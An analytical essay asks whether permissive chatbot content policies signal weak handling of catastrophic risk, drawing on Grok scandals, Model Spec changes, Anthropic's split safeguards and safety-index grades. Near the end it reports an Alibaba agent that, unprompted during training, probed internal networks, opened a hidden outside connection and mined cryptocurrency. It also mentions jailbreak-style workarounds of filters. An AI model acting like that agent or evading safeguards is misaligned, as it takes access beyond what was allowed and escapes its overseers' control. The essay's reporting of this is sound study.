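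The third premise is also open to question, because companies don't enforce rules only through training. A developer might rely on training alone to keep its chatbot polite, but use a separate filter to scan every conversation for instructions on making weapons. If the filter works well, users may find it very hard to get weapons advice from the chatbot even if they can talk it into insults.

The argument doesn't apply when the developer never prohibited the content. If OpenAI's model writes the explicit story about two people on a train while the rules forbid it, OpenAI has failed to control its model, and it is reasonable to wonder what else the model might do. If OpenAI allows such stories for verified adults and the model writes one for a verified adult, the model has worked as intended. The text could be identical in both cases, so an observer who sees only the story can't tell whether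 it is evidence of poor or good control.

People who accept the common-cause argument should also worry about over-refusal. OpenAI wants its model to explain lawful insider trading without a lecture, so a model that lectures anyway is disobeying its developer, as is one that swears when it shouldn't. Yet people rarely cite preachy chatbots as evidence that a company has lost control of its models.

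Grok's posts praising Hitler fall between a case where a model breaks its developer's rule and one where the developer set no rule. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI blamed instructions to "tell it like it is", not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce hate speech that users had already introduced. If so, xAI chose to permit offensive replies, and the praise for Hitler was an unintended result.

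Observers disagreed about whether the Grok episode was an accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called it an accident and a remarkable failure of alignment. James Medlock replied that it looked more like a success, given the things Musk posts. The common-cause argument applies only if Yudkowsky is right, and even then a deliberate choice to be more permissive was part of what went wrong. If Medlock is right, the worry is about Musk's aims. Mowshowitz leaned toward accident and suspected that xAI had retrained the model as well as changing its instructions. Experiments can test whether loosening a model in one area makes it behave worse in others, but this episode alone can't settle the question, because outsiders don't know everything xAI changed.

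### The norm-erosion argument

Unlike the signal and common-cause arguments, which concern what a company is already like, the norm-erosion argument concerns how it may change. Suppose a company drops a restriction because the product will sell, and nothing terrible happens. The employees who objected now look like worriers, and the next proposal seems like a small step from the new position. After several such steps, the company may be willing to do things its staff would have rejected at the start. It will also have had little practice at turning down money, which it may later need to do when the stakes are much higher than they are with erotica.

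The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the classic account of this kind of drift in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring meant to stop hot gas from escaping between sections of a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

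Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that partway through her research she realized she had made "a tremendous mistake." The apparent violations were consistent with NASA's rules. Engineers had known for years that the joints were not performing as designed. After each flight they examined the damage, tried to fix it, and formally accepted the remaining risk. The shuttle kept coming back, which seemed to confirm their judgment. They compared each new problem with what they had accepted last time, so they didn't notice how far their standard had moved since the 1970s.

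Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how anomalies "incrementally became redefined as normal." In the interview with Davies, Vaughan said the idea applied to organizations of every size, down to the family.

A company that relaxes its content rules needs a good reason to believe that the new standard is safe. Changing the rules openly and then following them is not a sufficient defense, because NASA followed its procedures too. If the company's reason is that the last relaxation caused no scandal, it is repeating NASA's mistake with worse feedback. NASA could inspect the O-rings after a flight, but a user's growing dependence on a chatbot may go unnoticed for months.

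Even so, lawful erotica is not deviance in Vaughan's sense. Morton Thiokol had designed the joint to seal, so any sign of escaping gas was evidence that it was not working as designed. A chatbot that writes an explicit story for an adult who asked for one has not malfunctioned. If the company had banned such stories mainly to protect its brand, lifting the ban changes a commercial judgment but not its margin of safety.

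Vaughan's concept would apply if the company had identified something as dangerous, kept seeing signs of the danger, and gradually decided that the signs were acceptable. For example, staff might learn that their age checks let some minors through, set a limit on how many, and then raise the limit whenever the system exceeded it. They might also gradually come to accept evidence that users were becoming dependent on companions. Either might happen in a product that offers erotica, but the drift would be in the company's response to a known danger rather than in its decision to allow erotica.

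The norm-erosion argument also requires drift to spread from one kind of risk to another, so that relaxing a rule about erotica eventually weakens a rule about pathogens. The Challenger case doesn't show this, because it concerned a single joint and the people who worked on it. NASA's later history is more suggestive. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return after foam from its fuel tank struck its wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept that too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, treated both accidents as cases of normalized deviance.

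The board put part of the blame on constraints that NASA had worked under throughout the shuttle program, and told the White House and Congress to accept responsibility for their share. This suggests that a common pressure led NASA to accept the dangers behind both accidents, rather than that tolerating leaking O-rings taught engineers to tolerate loose foam. Commercial pressure could play the same role at an AI company. It might lead managers to approve erotica and also to shorten the tests for dangerous capabilities without either decision influencing the other, in which case banning erotica would not protect the tests.

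In a more hopeful version of the argument, Barak wrote that people sometimes separate everyday safety from catastrophic risk, but that in many cases the two require "exercising the same muscles." He meant evaluating models for risks, being open about the results, researching ways to reduce the risks, and monitoring models after release. He argued that an industry that doesn't practice these things now will be unprepared when more is at stake.

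Barak's list does not include turning down profitable products. A company could practice everything on it with an erotic chatbot by studying whether the chatbot makes users dependent before releasing it, publishing the findings, and monitoring its effects after release. Barak's reasoning is a strong argument against releasing untested products, permissive or not, but it gives no reason to ban erotica that the company has tested.

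A separate claim is that companies need practice at giving up revenue. Altman was proud of having kept a "sex bot avatar" out of ChatGPT, which looks like an example of such practice. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica, which looks like the kind of decline one would expect if the norm-erosion argument is right. However, OpenAI's subsequent retreat shows that companies can reverse such a decline.

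How much practice at restraint a company gets from refusing to offer explicit content depends on how much money it loses by refusing. If the content would drive away business customers, refusing protects the company's revenue and does little to prepare it to delay a flagship model for months while a rival releases one.

### What each argument predicts

If the signal argument is right, companies that release products with easily avoidable harms should also test less for dangerous capabilities, and publish the results late or not at all. A developer with no age checks but thorough, published tests of whether its models help with pathogens would be evidence against the argument. The argument could still hold if a company with a polite chatbot skipped such tests, because politeness isn't strong evidence of safety. It doesn't apply to a company that offers erotica to adults with sensible precautions.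 So few companies build the most advanced models that even if all of them fit the pattern, the cause could be coincidence or one owner's temperament.

The common-cause argument implies more about models than about companies. Tricks that get a chatbot to break a rule against insults should often get it to break its rules about weapons too, and better training against one kind of failure should help with the other. A model that was easy to provoke into forbidden insults but very hard to get weapons advice from would be evidence against the argument. If a developer trained two otherwise identical models and allowed only one to swear, both should be equally good at refusing to help with a weapon. If the swearing model were worse at this, the permissive training itself would be the cause, which is a separate and more worrying possibility.

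The norm-erosion argument implies that a company relaxes its content rules before it weakens its rules on catastrophic risk, and that managers use the earlier decision to justify the later one. A company that allowed erotica for years while keeping or tightening its catastrophic-risk policy would be evidence against the argument. If a company loosened both soon after a rival pulled ahead, competition would be the simpler explanation. Internal documents could show which explanation was correct, but outsiders seldom see them and will usually have only the dates of the policy changes.

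## The view that content rules and catastrophic-risk rules are separate matters

Defenders of this view think a company can be permissive about content and strict about catastrophic risks, just as a landlord can allow pets and still insist on smoke alarms. They therefore think Grok's insults and OpenAI's erotica plan reveal little about how xAI and OpenAI handle catastrophic risks, and that people who read more into them wrongly assume a company has a single attitude to safety.

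### Different harms, tools and documents

One argument for treating the two kinds of rules separately is that they guard against different harms. An explicit story or an insult mainly affects the person who reads it, and a company that has been too lax about swearing can easily tighten the rule next week. A pathogen could kill people who have never used a chatbot, and a later policy change could not undo those deaths. A company can therefore reasonably tolerate different error rates for each. In its rules on swearing, it can balance offense against freedom and accept some mistakes in both directions. With pathogens, it may be worth turning away thousands of harmless students to stop one attacker.

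Companies can also use different tools for the two kinds of rules, such as a filter to block instructions for making chemical weapons and retraining to keep the chatbot from offending some group of people. People who hold this view describe the filter as caution about a dangerous capability and the retraining as censorship, and they see no reason why someone who objects to the retraining should object to the filter. In practice, though, companies use both tools for both kinds of rules, since they also filter out pornography and train chatbots to refuse questions about weapons.

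Developers often address severe risks in separate documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other topics, covert abilities in its models, how the company monitors their internal use, and its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the Model Spec. The evidence that teams are also separate is more mixed. Anthropic has built a team around chemical and biological weapons, but in French-Owen's account of OpenAI, the staff who worked on "practical risks" dealt with hate speech as well as biological weapons.

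Academics draw a related line between AI ethics and AI safety. The mathematician Olle Häggström describes AI safety as mainly about what happens once AI is powerful enough to compete with humanity for control, and AI ethics as about present-day problems such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was on leave to work at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought the terms were more or less synonyms, but he had since learned that the two communities despised each other. Content policy falls mostly on the ethics side, although erotica for consenting adults doesn't fit either field very well.

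However, Häggström does not support the separability view. He calls the difference between the fields "mostly one of emphasis" and ends by urging the two camps to unite. He also rejects the common practice of labeling one set of problems near-term and the other long-term, since many experts' estimates of when AI might rival humanity have shrunk from decades to less than ten years. The division of work among researchers is weak evidence that the problems are unrelated, just as heart disease and cancer are treated in different hospital departments even though smoking can cause both.

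### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's most capable model is an example of severe-risk controls varying independently of content rules. On 9 November 2026 the company released it in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields, as the only difference. A virologist with access to Mythos may therefore get an answer that Fable would withhold, though both would presumably respond the same way to a request for a steamy story.

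The arrangement dates from June 2026, when Anthropic released the first pair. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it would send queries on some topics to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that this applied to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation, and that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the risky ones. A user who triggers the safeguard still gets a reply, but from a model that would be less useful to an attacker.

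Anthropic soon tightened these safeguards in some ways and loosened them in others. At the start of July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had a new filter against one technique for getting around its restrictions. The technique had prompted US export controls, and the filter blocked it in more than 99% of cases.

At launch, Fable 5 handed almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic rewrote the rules its filter uses to separate permitted questions from risky ones, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. Fable 5 would now interpret lab results and explain symptoms far more often, but Anthropic still barred work in fields such as virology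 and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

Neither change required a decision about sex, swearing or politics. OpenAI could do the reverse by lifting only its erotica rule for verified adults.

Outsiders can also dispute a company's judgments about severe risk using evidence unrelated to its content policy. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its new model, Mythos, had not reached the company's next threshold for biological danger, but he disputed its decision that the model had not reached one of the thresholds for autonomy. He based part of his objection on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

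Even so, the safeguards on Fable don't deal only with catastrophe. One rule prohibits distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. That rule protects Anthropic's business, whether or not it also benefits the public. A filter against biological weapons can also produce refusals that look prudish. After the August change, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made." Such a refusal would come from the weapons filter and wouldn't be evidence of Anthropic's attitude to sex.

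The example also depends on Anthropic's choice to use filters around the model, which are easy to adjust one at a time. A company that made its chatbot more permissive by retraining it could be less confident that nothing else had changed.

### Cases near the line

Companies have to write rules for many cases that are harder to classify than a dirty joke or a pandemic. The table uses OpenAI's policies as an example.

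| Output | Policy that covers it | Who suffers the harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotica for adults | Content policy | Usually nobody, but possibly a user who becomes dependent | Mostly |
| Slurs in fiction | Content policy | The people the slurs demean, especially if the story is a pretext | Mostly |
| Sexual images of real people | Content policy | The person shown, who never agreed to it | Rarely, because copies spread |
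| Self-harm advice | Content policy | The user and the user's family | Not if the user dies |
| Emotional dependence | Content policy, along with product design | The user and people close to them | Often, but slowly |
| Mass persuasion | Content policy, and until 2025 the catastrophic-risk policy as well | The public, including people who never used the chatbot | Sometimes, but perhaps not before an election |
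| Pathogen instructions | Both | Potentially anyone | No |

Erotica and slurs in fiction clearly fall under content rules. Pathogen instructions belong with catastrophic risk, even though refusing to provide them is a content rule. The other four cases are harder to classify.

A fake nude of a real person does lasting harm to someone who may never have used the chatbot. The autonomy argument does not justify allowing it, since the victim made no choice. A test for dangerous capabilities would also be little help, because even a mediocre image generator can do this damage. The company needs firm rules, good filters and a quick way to handle complaints, all of which are ordinary content work.

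Self-harm advice can be fatal, and the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec covered it and weapons in a single rule against dangerous information. In the 2024 review *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz proposed splitting this into a rule against enabling catastrophes, such as those involving chemical or biological weapons, and a rule against enabling or encouraging self-harm. Mowshowitz wrote that both seemed like good rules, but that one was much more important to follow precisely and had to be far more robust to workarounds. A reader guessed that this meant the catastrophe rule and, if so, disagreed.

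Failures of ordinary content rules can also kill many people, which is some reason not to treat them as separate from catastrophic risks. If a chatbot with a billion users gave a fatal answer to one in a million of them, a thousand people would die, though separately and perhaps without much publicity. Separate rules still make sense as engineering. Someone planning an attack may rephrase a request a hundred times, so the weapons rule has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it. A person in despair is less likely to do that, and mostly needs a chatbot that interprets their messages correctly.

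Emotional dependence is harder to classify because no single reply causes it. A filter that checks one message at a time may have nothing to block, and a test of the model's capabilities won't show how months of conversation affect a lonely person. The company would have to study its users over time.

OpenAI has moved mass persuasion from its catastrophic-risk rules to its content rules. Its 2023 catastrophic-risk policy listed persuasion as one of four main categories of dangerous capability. Häggström explains why it might belong there. He argues that an AI seeking power without robots could get people to act for it, and would need to deceive and manipulate them. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under that policy and left it to the Model Spec and its usage policies. Anthropic reports on malicious influence campaigns in the chapter of its system card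 about AI agents, separately from biological threats. Manipulative text was still harmful after OpenAI's change, so the change shows that a company has some discretion over which policy covers a danger.

Catastrophic-risk cases differ from content cases mostly in how many people a single failure could hurt, rather than in how badly it hurts each person or whether they can recover. Content rules also cover suicide and faked nudes, where the harm can be permanent. People who think content policy is about swearing and sex scenes will therefore underestimate what a company risks by neglecting it, and may dismiss evidence of carelessness because it is "only" about content.

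### One rulebook for insults and shutdown

OpenAI puts its rules about insults in the same document as its rules about human control of AI, which might seem to count against the view that they are separate matters. The October 2026 revision is a useful test of that view because outsiders could see which rules changed together.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company updated the spec because models now take more consequential actions, and so need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The company dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin reported, and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant."

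Mowshowitz found the new document philosophically and practically similar to the old one, but welcomed a new section requiring GPT to actively support attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down, and to flag any evidence that it is misaligned or that its oversight is compromised. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases.

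OpenAI also changed its account of what root rules are for, putting less emphasis on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command, and more on private information and obeying the law. Mowshowitz called this a bad change but noted that both versions contain most of the key elements.

Another objection concerned side effects, the unintended changes an AI agent makes while carrying out a task. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete files the user wanted. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the demotion, although Claude Opus's answer, when he consulted it, was that the change made no functional difference given what users could already do. OpenAI also added a root-level instruction to treat side effects as real even when a task looks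 like a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise.

This pattern mostly supports the view that the two kinds of rules are separate. In one revision, OpenAI removed advice on style, strengthened one rule about oversight, weakened another about side effects and left its red lines unchanged, so content rules and catastrophic-risk rules don't have to change together. Similarly, a criminal code can cover both littering and murder, and nobody would take a lower fine for littering to mean that murder is more acceptable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also puts the red-line principles in an overview meant mainly for human readers, before the instructions to the model. Mowshowitz read that generation of the document as essentially three specifications: a chain of command, safety rules and performance rules.

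The chain of command is a better reason to doubt this view than the shared document is. A model follows OpenAI's rules on erotica and weapons partly because it ranks the company's instructions above the user's. If a user persuaded it to reverse that ranking, both rules would fail at once, unless a filter caught the result. The ranking also lets OpenAI set the rules independently, by giving each its own level. The policies are therefore separable as long as the model reliably obeys the chain of command, and people who make the common-cause argument doubt that it does.

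### Separable in principle, separate in practice

Fable and Mythos show that Anthropic can vary its safeguards for severe risks without changing its content rules, but the decisions behind the two may still be related, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

The same leaders usually decide on content rules and catastrophic-risk rules, and usually at the same time, because a company launches one model on one date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 covers both the Fable and Mythos configurations, and the card for version 5.2 has chapters on biological threats, cyberattacks, everyday harmlessness and alignment. If the tests for one chapter overrun, managers must delay the launch, shorten the other tests or release the model with something unfinished. At OpenAI, anyone may propose a change to the Model Spec, but a broad group from across the company approves the final version. According to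 OpenAI, product, legal and communications staff weigh in alongside safety staff, so people responsible for avoiding lawsuits or bad press have a say in a document that also covers shutdown.

The history of Fable 5's biology filter shows how commercial pressure can reach severe-risk controls. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly," which meant they caught some harmless requests. Customers complained, much as they do when a chatbot won't write a sex scene, and two months later the company cut the number of questions the filter diverted by 85%. Anthropic may well have been right both times. Its tests had shown that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker significant help, which is a good reason to start strict, and a better filter can let students through without letting attackers through. But the 85% figure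 doesn't show how many dangerous questions now get past the filter.

Staff time also links the two kinds of rules, because work on one could hurt or help work on the other. Häggström, writing about ethics and safety as research fields, points out that attention to one takes attention from the other only if the total is fixed, and that growing interest in one may instead increase the total. He cites two preliminary studies that lean toward the more hopeful possibility, but they cover media attention, resources for the fields and public opinion, so they are weak evidence about a company facing a launch deadline. An engineer at such a company who spends a week on slurs can't spend that week on pathogens, but may build a better filter that the pathogen team can use.

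The signal argument is strongest when one executive decides both how flirtatious the chatbot should be and whether the model is ready to launch. It is much weaker if a separate group with its own budget runs the tests for severe risks and can stop the launch.

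## Does permissiveness predict how a developer handles severe risks? The evidence from xAI and its rivals

Elon Musk runs xAI and has a great deal of influence over its rules on both chatbot content and severe risks. He has promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals. If permissive content and weak handling of severe risks go together anywhere, they should do so at xAI. But evidence from one company can't establish a general rule, so it is also worth checking whether its rivals fit the pattern.

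### What went wrong with Grok

xAI apologized for Grok's posts praising Hitler in July 2025, but Grok 4, which it launched that month without a system card, soon had a related problem. Nolan reports that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the system prompt and published the new wording. Testers could hardly have predicted the meme, but they could have noticed before launch that Grok looked up its own identity online and repeated what it found.

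A much larger scandal began around the start of January 2026, when people on X used Grok to undress others in photographs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, cites two counts. Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one 24-hour period. Researchers also found that it made about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. The counts may have used different definitions, but both imply well over 100,000 images a day.

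xAI responded on 4 January by warning that users who made illegal content would face consequences. On 15 January it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Investigations then found that the separate Grok app would still make such images, which people could share on X. In March, three teenagers sued xAI, alleging that its image generator had used photos of them to produce child sexual abuse material.

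New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX on 1 December 2026. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the complaint alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of people in the state, including children, without their consent, and that the companies ignored years of warnings, some from staff. The state's attorney general still has to prove these allegations.

Former employees have described the company in similar terms. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports on interviews that two of them gave to The Verge after half of xAI's founders had left. One said that many people had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.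 Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to make the company faster.

Both sources were anonymous and had left the company, so they may have had grievances. "Zero safety" was also an exaggeration, since xAI had already published some test results. But the claim about Musk's motive is important because his attitude to erotica is a good guide to his attitude to pathogens if he regards every safety measure as censorship, but not if he objects only to restrictions on speech.

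A lawsuit by a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, bears on this more directly. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim, who now heads an AI safety think tank, says xAI fired him for raising concerns. He left in September 2025 and sued in June 2026, days before SpaceX was due to go public. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese account of the complaint, says Kim had worried in particular that Grok might incite discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. xAI and SpaceX had not commented when that article appeared. If a court accepts Kim's account, the same company culture suppressed warnings about both offensive content and weapons, as the signal argument predicts.

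### xAI's record on severe risks

xAI published a catastrophic-risk policy, its Risk Management Framework, in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found some useful thresholds in it, meaning test results that would count as a warning of danger. But xAI had not said who has the authority to act on those results, and no procedure connected a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. The reviewers therefore called the thresholds "effectively non-binding." A model could fail a test and the company could launch it anyway without breaking its own rules.

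xAI did test its models. Its November 2025 report on Grok 4.1 gave results for general knowledge of biology, spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, understanding scientific papers, genetic cloning, and chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. Grok 4.1 did about as well as Grok 4 on these. In cybersecurity, it performed much like other leading models and well below human professionals.

These tests had large gaps. xAI did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level or report whether the model could carry out AI research, an ability that some people fear would let AI systems improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise. By comparison, when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with biological and chemical weapons, it used eleven outside specialists as well as written questions, and it included versions of the model trained not to refuse. The Future of Life Institute also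 found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The institute relies mainly on public documents, so xAI could have had a team that it didn't describe, but a company with a good safety team would have had good reason to mention it.

Musk has since folded xAI into SpaceX, and the business that makes Grok now calls itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Its models may also have improved. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company said in September 2026 that Grok 4.7 had set records on two benchmarks of how well models block malicious requests, one for biology and one for cybersecurity.

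That result supports the separability view. The company behind Grok still faced lawsuits over sexual images of children, yet by its own account its new model was the best at refusing dangerous biology requests. But these benchmarks measure only refusals, so they don't show whether anyone at SpaceX would delay a model launch because of a bad result.

Some people in government have treated Grok's content as a security problem. In December 2025 the Pentagon selected xAI for a suite of AI tools open to about three million military and civilian staff. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about plans to give Grok access to classified networks. She cited Grok's antisemitic posts, its sexual images of children, and its "advice on how to commit murders and terrorist attacks." All of these are good reasons to dislike Grok, but some are weaker reasons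 than others to distrust it with classified information.

### Choices, accidents and missing tests

xAI's incidents are easier to interpret after separating deliberate permissiveness, failure of control and absence of testing. A company is deliberately permissive when the chatbot does what its makers wanted. Control fails when the chatbot does something they tried to prevent. Testing is absent when they didn't look.

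Grok swears, is willing to offend, and has a flirtatious companion, Ani, because Musk wanted a permissive chatbot. People may reasonably think this makes it a bad product, but it is weak evidence about whether xAI could keep Grok from helping someone grow a pathogen.

The Hitler posts were at least partly a failure of control, if xAI was right that they were an unintended result of telling Grok to be blunt. A developer that can't predict the effect of a few lines in a system prompt may also misjudge the effect of a change to its weapons safeguards.

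The sexual images involve all three. Until 15 January, xAI let Grok's account on X edit photos of real people to put them in bikinis, so many of the images probably resulted from what the company chose to allow. It presumably never meant to allow sexual images of children, so those were a failure of control. When xAI restricted the account on X, people could get around the restriction by using the app. Either the company had not checked whether its fix worked everywhere, or it had never intended the fix to cover the app.

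xAI's response to the images is better evidence of how it would handle severe risks than the content of the images. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model needs to find out how far it extends, fix it quickly and confirm that the fix worked. xAI took eleven days to go from blaming users to announcing a restriction, and the restriction left an obvious gap. A similar delay could be disastrous if a model had begun helping people with biological weapons.

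xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it published no results with the launch. This bears directly on severe risks, whether the tests were missing or only unpublished.

Deliberate permissiveness may still have contributed to the other failures. Staff who believe the owner regards safeguards as censorship may be reluctant to propose any, including ones against weapons. One of the former employees said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If that's accurate, the danger comes from employees being unable to object, and a company with a polite chatbot could have the same problem.

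### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The main published comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, prepared the evidence for 37 indicators. Each expert graded the domains within their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

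The table gives the overall score and three domain grades. Current Harms covers the damage models do now and their results on safety benchmarks. Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and Safety Frameworks covers catastrophic-risk policies. The last column is the overall score recalculated from the published letter grades, leaving out Current Harms.

| Company | Overall score | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Average without Current Harms |
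|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | 1.9 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | C- | 1.1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | D- | 0.3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | F | 0.1 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | 0.1 |

Using xAI's position to argue that permissive companies handle severe risks badly is partly circular, because harmful content is part of what the experts graded. They gave xAI an F for Current Harms, citing the mass generation of sexual images, including images of minors. That F lowered xAI's overall score, so the score isn't independent evidence about severe risks.

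In the last column, which leaves out Current Harms, xAI ties with Alibaba and scores slightly above Z.ai, although the letter grades are rounded, so small differences mean little. xAI is still far behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The image scandal can therefore explain why xAI ranks below the two Chinese companies, but not why it ranks so far below the leaders.

New indicators may also have contributed to xAI's fall. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that in the previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ or C overall, while the other five companies got a D or D-. xAI was fourth, ahead of Meta and the three Chinese companies, five months after the Hitler posts. It dropped to seventh in the new edition, for which the Future of Life Institute added two indicators under Current Harms. One of them covers major safety incidents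 and how companies responded.

Disclosure can also affect a company's ranking, because companies can supplement the public evidence by answering a survey. xAI had answered it for earlier editions but not for this one, while Meta, the only American company that didn't answer in 2025, did so this time. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies' actions in those months could justify the change, but some of it may reflect who answered the survey. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

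The institute also campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban. A company could test its models thoroughly and still lose marks for not endorsing it. But this is only one of 37 indicators, so it can't explain the large gaps in the table.

The Index also has no separate measure of permissiveness, meaning how readily a chatbot will write erotica, slurs or political opinion for an adult who asks. Four of the nine indicators under Current Harms are safety benchmarks, and the institute describes one of them as aligned with regulations and company policies. Since many of those policies restrict sexual or hateful content, a deliberately permissive model may also lose marks there. A proper study would score permissiveness separately, then compare it with the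 scores for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks alone. Even then, nine companies would be too few to separate the effect of permissiveness from those of money, nationality and experience.

### Companies that don't fit the pattern

Chinese developers are the best examples of companies with firm content rules and poor grades on severe risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, binding national rules in China require AI companies to assess their services' security before launch, label AI-generated material and make their models refuse certain requests. Violators may be fined up to 5% of their turnover or lose their license. But no binding national rule explicitly covers the severe risks of the most advanced models.

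The grades follow the same pattern. The experts thought Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks and gave it a C- for Current Harms, but they gave it an F for Risk Assessment. Alibaba had published no catastrophic-risk policy, and the documentation for its flagship model did not mention testing whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. xAI got an F for Current Harms but a D- for Risk Assessment, because it had run some of those tests. Predicting severe-risk testing from content restrictions would have ranked these two companies in the wrong order.

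Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary policies because they expect the government to set the rules, so an F could partly reflect a difference in custom. A law requiring refusals also doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model, since DeepSeek is subject to the same national rules as Alibaba but did badly on the safety benchmarks.

Alibaba also had an incident closer to loss of control than anything Grok is known to have done. During a training run, an experimental agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do any of this. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity before the researchers noticed it. They then described the incident in a paper, and one of the experts credited the company with handling it properly. Testing the company's chatbot on sex, insults or politics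 would not have predicted ROME's behavior, which had nothing to do with those subjects.

Meta is an exception in the other direction. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved letting minors use companion chatbots for romantic and sexual purposes despite warnings from staff. Meta said the filings relied on selective evidence. The experts gave the company a D- for Current Harms, yet its work on severe risks improved. Meta published a new catastrophic-risk policy in April 2026 and concluded from tests that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, posed a high risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons. The company said its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower before release.

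The alleged conduct is still just as serious, but Meta's improvement shows that a company can neglect one danger while starting to take another more seriously. Meta may have improved because new laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report on catastrophic risks.

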